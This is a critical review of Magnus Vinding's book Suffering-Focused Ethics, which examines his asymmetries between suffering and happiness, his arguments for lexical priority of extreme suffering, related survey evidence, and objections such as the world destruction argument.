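# Magnus Vinding's Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications (2020)

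## What the book claims and why it treats suffering and happiness differently

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* is a work of moral philosophy by the Danish author Magnus Vinding, published by Ratio Ethica in Copenhagen in May 2020. Vinding argues that reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, should take priority over creating happiness. He devotes eight chapters to that case and ten to how to reduce suffering in practice, on topics ranging from animal advocacy to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, someone who thinks we should maximize happiness minus suffering and weigh the two equally. He says he dismissed arguments like the ones he now makes mainly because he avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get.

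Vinding defines suffering as a state of feeling that is bad overall at a given moment, and happiness as one that is good overall. A moment can include pain or bittersweet sorrow without counting as suffering, as long as the experience as a whole is not disagreeable. Extreme suffering is so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest. Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. It includes negative utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if it minimizes suffering. It can also include pluralist views, which recognize several independent values or duties, such as reducing suffering and not killing.

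Vinding defends two claims. The core claim is that reducing suffering deserves foremost priority in practice. The stronger claim is that minimizing extreme suffering matters more than anything else. Vinding points out in a note to his introduction that the stronger claim implies the core claim, but not the reverse. Someone who rejects the stronger claim, perhaps because it seems to recommend destroying the world, would therefore need a further argument to reject the core claim.

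### Five asymmetries

Chapter 1 lists ways in which suffering and happiness are asymmetric, starting with the creation of new lives. Many philosophers think we have a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no strong reason to create a happy one. In a thought experiment Vinding borrows from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, you can fly first either to a planet where you could make 1,000 miserable beings happy or to an empty planet where you could create a million happy beings. Many people would choose the inhabited planet. Gloor and Mannino use a second comparison to test whether this is only because we care little about beings who do not exist yet. They think most of us would rather see a thousand existing people go from happy to miserable than see a million miserable lives added to the world. The misery of merely possible beings therefore seems to count in full, unlike their happiness.

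The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that any argument that creating miserable lives is bad also supports the view that creating flourishing ones is good. Vinding replies in his later *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that some arguments support only the first claim. He argues that suffering is a problem for whoever experiences it, whereas missing pleasure is a problem only if some existing being is deprived of it. This shows that the asymmetry is coherent, but it won't persuade a reader who thinks an empty planet is a missed opportunity.

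The next asymmetry is one of quantity. Vinding cites Adam Smith's observation that a healthy man with no debts and a clear conscience has little to gain and a great deal to lose. Suffering seems to reach much greater extremes than happiness does. He then makes the more contentious claim that suffering also prevails in the world as it is, meaning that the disvalue of all suffering exceeds the value of all happiness, by whatever standard a reader finds plausible on an outside view. He bases this largely on wild animals. When a pair has thousands of young and the population is stable, only two of them on average live long enough to reproduce, and most of the others soon starve, fall ill or are eaten. This claim is less independent support for his view than it seems, because readers who don't already weigh suffering heavily may conclude that happiness outweighs it.

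Suffering is also easier to bring about than happiness. A single fall can leave a person in pain for life, but no single event guarantees lasting joy. People develop tolerance to pleasure but hardly any to severe pain. If these claims are right, a given effort will usually achieve more by reducing misery than by making contented people happier.

Philosophically, the most important asymmetry is that of quality. Someone who is suffering feels a need for their state to change, while someone who is content but has little joy does not. Vinding imagines pills that could make happy people as happy as possible. He says it would not be urgent to hand them out, but it would be urgent to help someone who collapsed in agony in front of us. He concludes that reducing suffering always has priority over increasing happiness, however large the increase. A critic could accept the example but doubt the conclusion,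 because our sense of emergency developed around injury and death and may be a poor measure of what we lose by delaying a happiness that nobody has ever felt.

The last asymmetry is in knowledge. People agree more readily on which kinds of suffering to fight than on which kinds of happiness to promote. Some philosophers hold that no life is good enough to be worth starting, but nobody denies that some lives are too bad to start. This difference in confidence gives anyone unsure about what is valuable a reason to begin with suffering.

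### A day of agony for ten years of bliss

In section 1.2, Vinding tries to put a figure on the gap between suffering and happiness. He considers an offer of ten years of maximal bliss in exchange for some period of the very worst suffering, where the alternative is a neutral, untroubled state. Many people would refuse outright. Some might accept an hour of suffering, and a few perhaps a whole day, which he guesses is about the most anyone would accept. Ten years is 3,650 days, so even those few would require 3,650 days of bliss for one day of suffering.

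The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Let *s* be the badness of a day of agony and *h* the goodness of a day of bliss. Someone who accepts the deal thinks that 3,650*h* is at least as large as *s*, so their ratio *s*/*h* is at most 3,650. Only a refusal gives a lower limit. For example, someone who turns down two days of agony for the same 3,650 days of bliss must put the ratio above 1,825. The calculation also assumes that every day of bliss is equally good, and it leaves out dread beforehand and trauma afterwards.

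The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that a person may judge such a tradeoff differently at home in front of her computer than under torture. Few readers have felt the worst agony and perhaps none the greatest bliss, so comparing the two is partly guesswork. A choice about one's own life also doesn't settle what one may impose on others. The example still shows that hardly anyone who thinks it through would treat a day of the worst agony as equal to a day of the greatest bliss. It leaves open whether agony counts for more than equally intense bliss or is simply more intense, and the dispute with classical utilitarians is largely about this question.

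### Happiness as the absence of suffering

Chapter 2 offers a deeper explanation of the imbalance, suggesting that a happy experience may be good chiefly because it is free from suffering. Vinding finds versions of this idea in Epicurus, Schopenhauer and some forms of Buddhism, and in two recent views called anti-hurt and tranquilism. On the pure version, dreamless sleep, calm contentment and ecstasy all have zero value, and states that contain suffering have negative value. On the impure version, some happy states are better than others, but improving the state of those who suffer is always worth more than improving the state of those who do not.

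He suggests expressing the impure version in numbers by assigning ordinary negative numbers to states of suffering and infinitesimals to states of happiness. These infinitesimals are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and no finite sum of them reaches an ordinary positive number. Relief from suffering therefore has lexical priority over joy, which means that one instance of relief outranks any finite number of instances of joy. The formula is very demanding because it applies to mild suffering as well as to torment.

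An obvious objection is that people seek pleasure all the time and put up with pain to get it. Vinding answers that they may be escaping a dissatisfaction so familiar that they mistake it for neutrality. For example, visiting a friend relieves a longing for company, and exercising relieves the bad feeling of not having exercised. This is possible, but it is hard to see what experience could count against it. It is also hard to reconcile with his reply to critics who say that a merely contented person is missing something. He asks who we are to tell such people that they are wrong about their own state. Someone who reports going from fine to wonderful could object in the same way to the suggestion that they were dissatisfied before.

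Vinding's later writing leans further toward the pure version. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023) includes an argument that suffering has no positive counterpart in experience. In a joint introduction to the field, Knutsson and Vinding describe lives as flawed or flawless, with nothing above flawless, and they find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. They add that their suffering-focused views do not depend on this last claim, which few readers will accept.

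### Buying happiness with other people's suffering

Even a reader who thinks joy is a positive good may doubt that it can justify someone else's pain. In chapter 3, Vinding asks us to imagine one person being tortured on television for the pleasure of billions. If enough pleasure can outweigh any suffering, then with a large enough audience the torture becomes a duty. To answer the objection that the example involves more than happiness and suffering, he changes only the purpose, so that torturing one person now saves a crowd from even worse torture. This is still hard to accept but far easier to defend. Both versions use one person for the sake of others, so a rule against using people cannot explain the difference.

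But a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can explain the contrast without saying anything special about happiness. The people who benefit in the rescue version are facing torture, while the television audience is doing fine.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) involves no sadism. Everyone in the city of Omelas flourishes except one child, who lives locked in a basement in hunger and filth. Some citizens leave when they can no longer accept this. Vinding asks whether we would create such a city in the first place, rather than whether we would leave it, and he and many others answer no. In support, he cites Derek Parfit's compensation principle, on which benefits to a person who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burdens. Parfit called it "clearly true", with an exception for benefits to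 someone the burdened person loves. But Parfit also came to believe that some people's good lives could compensate for other people's bad lives, and Vinding complains that Parfit never explained how the two views fit together.

The principle doesn't cover trade-offs within one life. A person may think her own marathon worth the misery and still deny that her joy could make up for a stranger's misery. Several philosophers Vinding cites accept the trade within a life but reject it between lives. He is sympathetic to rejecting it within a life too, but he concedes that the case for this weakens as the suffering gets milder. It is strongest for torture and much less clear for a pinprick.

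In chapter 6, Vinding reaches the same practical priority from other starting points. Egalitarians favor the worst off, and Kant held that nobody can will a universal rule of ignoring people in distress. Contractualists look for principles that even those who fare worst could accept, and defenders of rights can hardly name a more important right than freedom from extreme suffering. Most of these arguments support the core claim but not the stronger one.

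### What the psychology shows

Vinding bases the view that bad states are stronger than good ones on "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" (2001), a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues. They reviewed research on relationships, trauma, learning, feedback, moods and much else, and found that bad events have more impact than good ones, with hardly any exceptions. The breadth of the evidence is impressive, but a finding that criticism affects people more than praise does not show how far agony exceeds ecstasy, let alone what either is worth morally.

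He also says that surveys support the intuition that preventing pain should count for more than promoting pleasure, and cites one from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with advanced technology. Max Tegmark wrote the survey to accompany his book on artificial intelligence, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. Anyone who came across the web page could respond, so the sample is large but not representative. The relevant question was what a future civilization should strive for, which is different from how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering.

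Caviola, Althaus and colleagues later put that second question to people directly. *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) reports their nine studies with 5,776 participants. In three of the studies, they asked what share of a population would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative".

| Happy people's experience | Unhappy people's experience | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
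|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Best bliss imaginable | Worst suffering imaginable | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Very mild happiness | Very mild unhappiness | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild, exactly as intense as the unhappiness | Mild, exactly as intense as the happiness | 61.8% | 1.6 |

On average, people give suffering slightly more weight than happiness, even when researchers stipulate that the two are equally intense. But the most common answer in the equal-intensity study was that a world is positive if 51 percent of its people are happy, which is also the classical utilitarian's answer. Part of the extra weight may reflect caution, since a respondent who wants to be sure that a world is "positive" will ask for a margin. Caviola and colleagues did not ask how many unhappy people would make a world negative.

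When Caviola and colleagues asked about time within a single life, respondents again settled on about 75 percent happiness, a ratio of 3 to 1 rather than 3,650 to 1. So on average they accepted lives that are one quarter something like torture. Either they failed to picture torture or Vinding is wrong about how permissive people are. The first explanation is quite believable, but it makes survey answers poor evidence for any view. Wording also matters a great deal, and people seem much stricter about causing an outcome than about rating it. In one pilot, participants said how many generally happy people a world would need before they would push a button to create it, if it also held 10 people who generally suffer. The median answer was 1,000. In an older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, all 14 participants refused to give one person a minute of intense pain so that ten others could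 have a minute of similarly intense pleasure, and 13 said that no number of others would be enough.

The results on new lives go against Vinding and show that the asymmetry about creating lives, whatever its merits, is not plain common sense. Caviola and colleagues had expected people to find adding a miserable person worse than adding a happy person is good, but they found no such difference, whether the existing world was empty or held 10 billion people.

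The asymmetry returns with larger populations. Participants in another of the studies preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but leaned toward one billion over ten billion, while their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger. Worries about crowding may explain some of this, since several participants mentioned them despite instructions to set them aside. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* builds on the pattern to argue that ordinary views favor preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. Bruno Contestabile's *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* goes further, applying the measured asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and getting a negative total for humanity. That total is weakly supported, because it depends on a weight that changes with the phrasing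 of the question. The study participants also preferred a miserable population with extra, slightly less miserable people in it, because the average was better.

### The classical utilitarian's answer

A classical utilitarian can accept much of chapter 1 without changing the theory. If the worst suffering is far more intense than the best happiness, equal weighing already counts that suffering as far worse than the happiness is good. If suffering is easier to prevent than happiness is to produce, maximizing the balance means working mostly on suffering. Toby Ord, a critic of negative utilitarianism whom Vinding quotes in a note, says that focusing on eliminating suffering seems to produce more value by classical utilitarian standards than giving equal attention to both. On this reading, the asymmetries of quantity and ease, and part of the one about knowledge, support the core claim for now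 without making happiness count for less. Only the asymmetries about urgency and new lives challenge equal weighing itself.

The agreement is fragile because it rests on facts that could change. Evolution may have made agony more intense than joy because missing a danger is more likely to kill than missing a pleasure, but minds built differently might feel bliss as intense as any pain. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, Vinding responds by asking what justifies a moral symmetry, even between states that people call similarly intense. The question is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter, since a classical utilitarian may think it natural to start by giving equal weight to equally intense states.

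The two sides disagree in practice about very large futures. In his introduction Vinding imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering. That is about a hundred million happy lives for each tormented one. Even a person who insists on 3,650 to 1 would have to approve, because this future contains about 27,000 times the happiness that ratio requires. A higher ratio only increases the number of happy lives needed. To reject such a future however many happy lives it contains, one needs either the rule that nobody may obtain happiness through another's torment or the stronger claim.

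## The argument that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering

The asymmetries in chapter 1 don't rule out the view that enough happiness would make up for torture. To rule it out, Vinding needs the stronger claim that minimizing extreme suffering matters more than anything else. He argues for this in chapter 4 by appealing to sympathy, without assuming that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and again in chapter 5, where he defends moral realism, the view that they do.

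### Whose judgment should count

Chapter 4 starts from the everyday rule that a pleasure is worth the suffering it requires if someone thinks it is. This rule can't settle conflicts between judgments. Someone in agony may judge that no good could outweigh her suffering, while someone at the height of bliss may judge that his joy outweighs even the worst suffering. They can't both be right, so we need another rule to choose between them. Vinding proposes siding with whoever is worst off.

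Vinding calls his conclusion the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. Under this principle, preventing suffering takes priority over everything else when the sufferer, even for one brief moment, finds it unbearable and judges that no positive good could outweigh it. Animals cannot make such judgments, so he includes their suffering when it feels about as intense as suffering that people judge this way.

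In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, an earlier version of the chapter, Vinding argues against the assumption, made by many classical utilitarians, that enough happiness could outweigh any instance of suffering. He points out that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never argued for this. The complaint is fair, but it leaves the question open, and in the book he agrees that we should not start by assuming either answer.

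So the argument depends heavily on the rule for settling conflicts, and other rules are possible. Perhaps neither person is a competent judge, because each is absorbed in one state and cannot imagine the other. Vinding says in a note that when he feels well he cannot faithfully imagine intense suffering. He compares this to binocular rivalry, in which a person whose two eyes receive different images sees only one at a time. But then someone in agony cannot faithfully imagine bliss either, so when she judges that nothing could outweigh her pain, she is comparing it with something she cannot imagine. It may still be kinder to err on her side, which is a good reason to give her judgment great but not unlimited weight.

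Vinding thinks common sense supports his view. Suppose two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would find the ride very pleasant and the other very unpleasant, and both will be fine if they don't ride. Most of us would keep them off, and Vinding thinks this holds even if many more children would enjoy the ride. He argues that if sparing one child an unpleasant ride matters more than the enjoyment of many, sparing someone torture must matter more even more clearly.

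The example is persuasive with two children, but less so with ten thousand. Schools take whole classes on trips that one child will hate, and few people think this is wrong. The example is also set up so that the children who miss the ride lose nothing that matters to them, which is close to what Vinding is trying to prove.

### Dax Cowart

The best evidence in chapter 4 is the real case of Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old pilot. In 1973 he and his father went to look at some land where a leaking pipeline had filled the air with propane, and the gas exploded when they tried to start their car. His father died, and Cowart lost much of his hands, eyes and ears and had severe burns on two thirds of his skin. For months he asked to die. Doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, and he tried several times to kill himself. He later earned a law degree, married, won a lawsuit that left him financially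 secure and described his life as happy. He still wished he had been killed rather than treated, and he thought no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through.

Vinding describes his principle as essentially a refusal to claim that Cowart was wrong. Cowart's case counters the suspicion that people call their suffering impossible to outweigh only because they are panicking, since he reached the same verdict years later, when his life was good.

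But one survivor's judgment is limited evidence for the principle. Other people who have been through terrible pain are glad to have lived, yet under the principle their later view cannot cancel what they felt at the time, since one unbearable moment is enough. Hindsight therefore counts only when it agrees with what the person judged at the worst moment. Cowart also had a grievance besides the pain, because doctors had overruled him for over a year. Most importantly, he was judging his own life. We can accept that he was right about it, and that his doctors should have listened to him, without concluding that preventing such moments takes priority over everything else for everyone.

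Vinding responds by asking who could overrule Cowart. If happy people say that their happiness justifies his agony, they are judging a burden that someone else bears, which Vinding finds deeply unsympathetic. This argument works well against imposing agony on one person for another's pleasure, but less well against a person who says that her own agony was worth it.

### The person dearest to you

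Vinding thinks the most serious objection, at least at first sight, is that saving the person you love most might be worth an instance of the very worst suffering. To test the principle, the loved one must otherwise die painlessly and without causing anyone grief, so that we aren't just weighing suffering against suffering. Many people would still choose to keep the loved one alive, especially if a stranger does the suffering. Vinding calls this partiality and asks us to imagine that the loved one must suffer the agony in order to live on. He then finds it clearer than ever that the painless death is better, and counts the objection as one of the strongest arguments for his view.

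Besides removing partiality, the change turns a trade between two people into a trade within one life, where people are much more willing to accept suffering. Many of us would want someone we love to get through a terrible hour and then live another forty years, and would expect them to want it too. Vinding himself guessed in chapter 1 that some people would accept an hour of the very worst suffering for ten years of bliss. He can reply that they would withdraw their consent once the hour began. They probably would, but that again raises the question of why the person during the hour should overrule the same person before and after it.

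Vinding also accepts that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of endurable suffering. He says we find this hard to believe partly because, in real life, long and intense pain nearly always becomes unbearable eventually. In section 8.12 he suggests multiplying both sides of the comparison by a billion. One second of agony becomes more than 30 years, and it then seems less strange to give it more weight than a correspondingly longer period of headaches or bliss.

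The multiplication corrects for our habit of neglecting very short experiences, but it does not help with severe suffering just short of the limit. One of Vinding's examples is Ahmad Qabazard, a Kuwaiti teenager whom Iraqi soldiers tortured for weeks and then killed. He refused to name other resistance fighters. He may have been protecting them from the same treatment, and so weighing suffering against suffering, or he may still have been able, in some sense, to consent. Vinding admits that not all of his examples clearly meet his definition. But if Qabazard could consent throughout, the principle ranks all those weeks below a split second in which someone else could not consent.

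### An "ought" inside the experience

The moral realist argument in chapter 5 has two premises:

- Suffering is bad in itself and carries normative force, meaning that it gives reasons to act against it.
- The badness and normative force of extreme suffering are qualitatively greater than those of anything else.

It follows that the most important thing about our actions is how far they minimize extreme suffering. Vinding concedes that both premises are hard to argue for and that only direct experience can ultimately confirm them, much as nobody can know what red looks like without seeing it.

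Vinding holds that people in agony directly feel that their state ought not to exist, rather than inferring it. He thinks this closes the gap that philosophers usually see between how things are and how they ought to be, because "this state ought not to occur" is itself a fact about the state. He compares people who deny this to someone who believes in lines but not in vectors, which are lines with a direction. In this analogy, plain facts are lines, and facts such as agony are vectors because they include an "ought". The comparison illustrates the idea but gives no evidence that such facts exist.

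Anger shows why the feeling alone is not enough. When someone pushes in front of us in a queue, we may feel strongly and at once that he deserves a slap, yet we don't conclude that we ought to slap him. Vinding could answer that anger is about something outside itself and can be mistaken about it, whereas suffering is bad as an experience and so leaves no room for error. This difference is real, and it makes it plausible that suffering is bad for the person who has it, but it doesn't show that the badness outranks everything else. If Vinding adds that anyone who has felt the worst suffering knows this, his claim can't be tested, because people who haven't felt it can't check, and anyone who disagrees can be dismissed as not having suffered enough.

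The same method can also support a different conclusion, that if agony contains an "ought not", bliss may contain an "ought". The philosopher Sharon Hewitt, whom Vinding cites as another defender of directly felt value, appears to treat happiness and suffering as morally symmetric.

Vinding next considers the objection that my agony gives me a reason to relieve it but gives you none. His answer depends on a view of personal identity in which only separate moments of consciousness exist, some closely connected and others not. Suppose John is in agony and reaches for a painkiller. The pill takes time to work, so the John who reaches for it is acting for a later John, whose experience he does not share. Vinding asks why, if the agony gives John a reason to help that later person, it gives no reason to help anyone else. He also imagines a brain whose halves have been disconnected, forming two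 subjects in one skull. It would be odd if the left half now had less reason to spare the right half pain, and just as odd if it mattered that two subjects were in different skulls. So he thinks that ignoring a stranger's agony is the same kind of mistake as ignoring your own agony tomorrow.

This is the most original part of the chapter and a good argument for impartiality. Someone might say that John has a special reason to help his later self because memory and intention connect them, but it is hard to explain why those connections should matter so much to how bad a pain is. But the same reasoning gives us reasons to care about a stranger's joy, so classical utilitarians can accept all of it, and the priority of suffering has to come from the other premise.

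Vinding supports that premise mostly with his earlier chapters and adds one new thought experiment. In it, the greatest scientists who will ever live are working in one room on knowledge that will never have any practical use, while a person in the next room burns alive for as long as they continue. Almost everyone would stop the research at once. The example is convincing about knowledge. But if happiness replaces knowledge, the argument is the same as the earlier one about torture on television, and readers who were not convinced by that one have no new reason to change their minds.

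### 10⁶⁰ headaches

The stronger claim also ranks extreme suffering above milder suffering, and here Vinding faces a more technical objection. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, takes two definitions from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. For two bad things A and B:

- A is strongly inferior to B if one A is worse than *n* Bs, for every finite number *n*.
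- A is weakly inferior to B if there is some number *m* such that *m* As are worse than *n* Bs, for every finite number *n*.

Strong inferiority is lexical priority in the sense used so far. The claim about the split second is an example of it.

Critics respond with the sequence argument, which uses a series of states running from torture (*S*₀) down to a mild headache (*S*₂₀) in 20 small steps. Suppose that at each step, 1,000 cases of the milder state are worse than one case of the more severe state. Then 1,000 cases of *S*₁ are worse than one case of torture, a million cases of *S*₂ are worse than those 1,000 cases, and so on. After 20 steps, the number of cases is 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰. That many mild headaches are therefore worse than one case of torture, so torture is not strongly inferior to headaches.

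The argument depends on three assumptions. At each step, enough cases of the milder suffering must outweigh one case of the more severe. These trades must scale up, so that if 1,000 cases outweigh one, a million outweigh a thousand. And "worse than" must be transitive, so that the comparisons hold across the whole chain. The argument so far compares only suffering with suffering, so to conclude that joy can outweigh torture, a critic must add that joy can outweigh headaches, which Vinding also denies.

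Some versions of the argument are easier to dismiss. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, discusses one that starts with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and multiplies the duration by ten, ending at 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees. He rightly objects that a lower temperature doesn't guarantee a milder experience, since a person who stays at 50 degrees for long enough will end up in agony. A version that uses separate headaches in separate people avoids this problem.

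### Three replies and what they cost

Vinding's first reply is that neighboring states may be too similar for either to be better or worse, so lexical priority appears only between states that are clearly different. But the sequence argument compares one torture with 1,000 slightly milder tortures. To block it, Vinding must say that somewhere in the series even 1,000 slightly milder cases, or a billion, are not worse than one more severe case. That is much harder to believe than that two similar pains are roughly on a par.

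Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, prefers a subtler version, based on work by the philosopher Simon Knutsson, in which statements can be true to a degree. In the series above, each state might be lexically worse than the next to degree 0.05. Over 20 steps the degrees could add up to 1, making torture fully lexically worse than a headache without a sharp break at any step. But ordinary true-or-false comparisons then no longer apply, and it is unclear how to act on comparisons that are true only to a degree. For example, knowing that one torture is lexically worse than a slightly milder one to degree 0.05 is little help in choosing between preventing it and preventing 1,000 of the milder ones.

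The second reply is that a sharp break may exist even if we don't know where it is. We could spread our confidence over the possible locations, perhaps with most of it near the point where a sufferer can no longer consent. This answers a critic who demands an exact location, but not the more serious complaint that every location looks wrong. Wherever the break is, one case just above it must be worse than any number of cases just below it, and not knowing where it is doesn't make that more acceptable.

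The third reply is that the severity of suffering may jump. A spring snaps if you stretch it slightly too far, and atoms move between energy levels with nothing in between. Similarly, a tiny change in the brain might make an experience enormously worse, in which case the neighboring states were never close in severity. This is the most interesting reply because evidence could bear on it. But physics explains why the change is sudden in springs and atoms, and we know of no comparable brain mechanism for suffering. Vinding mentions a theory that states of consciousness correspond to standing waves in the brain, which at best shows that a jump is possible. Even a jump would not be enough, because it could be finite, like the gap between two energy levels. If a pain suddenly became a million times worse, more than a million pains of the milder kind could still outweigh it.

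Vinding responds that we already accept one jump of the required type. No number of neutral experiences adds up to one mild pain, so he asks why any number of mild pains should add up to torture. But neutral experiences don't add up to a pain because each has zero badness, whereas a mild pain has some. Vinding suggests that a mild pain might still count as zero on a separate dimension of badness that applies only to severe pain. This suggestion is consistent, but it describes the conclusion more than it supports it.

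*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a recent Substack essay, compares a billion people who suffer just below the threshold with one person who suffers just above it. On a lexical view, the world with the billion is better, however large that number grows, even though nobody gains any happiness in return. A defender of the lexical view replied under the essay that the state "just below" would feel extremely different. He compared it to starting from 1 and subtracting a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, which never gets as low as 0.2. The arithmetic is right, since the total never falls below one half, but it doesn't show that suffering behaves the same way.

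### Giving up the single second

The definition of weak inferiority offers a better reply. In Vinding's example, three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. The series then runs from a stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torment. Enough cases of each item can outweigh the next, yet no number of stubbed toes can outweigh three seconds of torment. It is therefore wrong to assume that if enough stubbed toes can outweigh one second of torment, a larger number can outweigh three.

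This is most plausible if the three seconds belong to one person without a break, because torment may get worse as it continues. It is less plausible for three strangers who suffer one second each, where every trade would be acceptable alone but the three together would not. Jamie Mayerfeld, a philosopher Vinding often cites, holds a view of this kind, on which suffering has lexical priority only above a certain intensity and duration. Vinding presents it as an option, and it is his best answer to the sequence argument, but accepting it would require him to give up his claim in chapter 4 that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of endurable suffering.

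Weak inferiority is also enough for a more rigorous argument about happiness. In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows that some plausible principles imply that no amount of well-being can compensate for a certain depth of suffering. According to Rhys Southan's summary of the paper, this concerns suffering over a whole lifetime and other people's well-being. Roughly, the argument has two main steps. First, some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. Second, however many happy lives we create, adding enough slightly bad lives makes the whole package worse than creating nobody. Replacing the slightly bad lives with the terrible ones makes the package even worse, so no number of happy lives can make up for the terrible ones.

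This case is stronger than the one in chapter 4 because it doesn't depend on whose judgment we trust in a moment of agony. But the sequence argument casts doubt on its first step, and Mogensen examines the conclusion without treating it as established. Rejecting lexical priority doesn't remove every difficulty either. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views*, Elliott Thornley considers the same problem for good lives. He argues that views on which quantity can always make up for quality face a matching dilemma: either some life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or the ranking of populations has radical gaps.

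### Very large but finite weight

Lexical priority causes further problems when outcomes are uncertain. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, imagines that we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of the worst suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. In expectation, 100 million of the small animals can suffer this badly, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones, so we should help the small ones. Someone who holds a lexical view therefore need not ignore beings whose suffering is probably mild. But by the same reasoning, even the smallest reduction in the chance of one unbearable moment would take priority over the certain relief of any number of headaches. In a note to section 8.11, Vinding suggests that we might round very small probabilities down to zero, but this adds another cutoff that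 needs defending.

Vinding himself describes a simpler option, which is to accept that enough headaches would in theory be worse than torture but think that so many could never exist. In the headache example, the number required can quickly become impossible. Vinding's introduction cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain 10⁶⁰ human life-years, so one headache per life-year would be enough to match the torture. If each step required 10,000 milder cases instead of 1,000, the total would rise to 10⁸⁰, or 10²⁰ headaches in every year of every life.

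A finite weight can do the same for happiness. The imagined future with 10²⁴ tormented people has about 100 million happy lives for each tormented one, so anyone who thinks a tormented life is more than 100 million times as bad as a happy life is good will reject it. They would have to accept that future if it had enough additional happy lives, but they would not need a threshold at which suffering outranks everything else.

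## Objections about ending the world, death and one-sidedness

Anyone who puts extreme suffering first faces an old objection, whether they give that suffering infinite weight or only very great weight. Suppose a button could end all sentient life instantly and painlessly, with no fear beforehand and nobody left to grieve. If nobody presses it, countless people and animals will suffer agony for as long as life lasts. If minimizing suffering comes first, pressing the button seems right. Yet most people think killing everyone would be about the worst thing anyone could do.

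The objection applies even if the world ends violently, since a violent end could still cause less suffering than it prevents. It also applies to good worlds. In one version, the world has become a paradise where the only suffering left is mild and brief, and negative utilitarianism still implies that killing everyone would be right. Vinding's stronger claim avoids this implication because it ranks only extreme suffering above everything else and leaves open what matters once there is none. But the objection would apply again if anyone in the paradise had even one moment of unbearable suffering.

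### From Popper to Ord

In English, the objection began as a reply to Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that we should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher R. N. Smart named this principle negative utilitarianism in 1958 and argued that it would favor destroying the world. Ord adds that Popper agreed this would probably follow if the principle were a test of right action, but he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

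A paper by Simon Knutsson (2017, published in *Inquiry* in 2019 as *The world destruction argument*) traces the objection a little further back, to 1955, when the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish against his own theory that no good can counterbalance certain evils. That theory is closer to Vinding's stronger claim than anything Popper wrote.

Ord wrote his essay in 2013 for friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He argues that if happiness counts for nothing, we should be indifferent between a joyful utopia and a world whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. He also argues that if happiness counts only as a tiebreaker, we should reduce the utopia to muzak and potatoes to spare one inhabitant a thorn prick. He uses a form of the sequence argument against thresholds like Vinding's.

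Ord directs his main argument at every version of the theory. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure how much each contributes to a person's well-being. Everyone would gain, but if suffering counts ten times as much morally, the trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40, and we ought to prevent it. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives suffering more weight than it has for the sufferer, but not for someone who gives torment enormous weight because it is that bad for its victim.

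The stronger claim is less open to objection than it seems because it doesn't cover people who exercise or stay hungry until the end of a film, but it does cover someone who would knowingly accept an hour of unbearable pain in exchange for decades of life. Vinding allows in a note that one could apply his principle only to trade-offs between different people, which would avoid this result.

Ord also says that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding's 2022 *Point-by-Point Critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, calls this inaccurate and names several philosophers. J. W. N. Watkins described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf defends a related principle for decisions about population. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist place themselves in the negative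 utilitarian family, although they have also endorsed the world destruction objection. Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord for making strong claims without enough caveats or references to opposing work. These corrections are fair, but they don't refute Ord's arguments.

### Is it absurd to press the button?

In section 8.1, Vinding accepts that on his view it would be right, in theory, to press a button that ended the world if the only alternative were life with extreme suffering. He notes that a button that ended extreme suffering and let life go on could be better still. He asks whether we would still find his conclusion absurd while watching the being who is suffering most on Earth right now, and whether we would press a button to create a world with such suffering. If we would hesitate to create that world, he thinks we should also hesitate to call ending it absurd.

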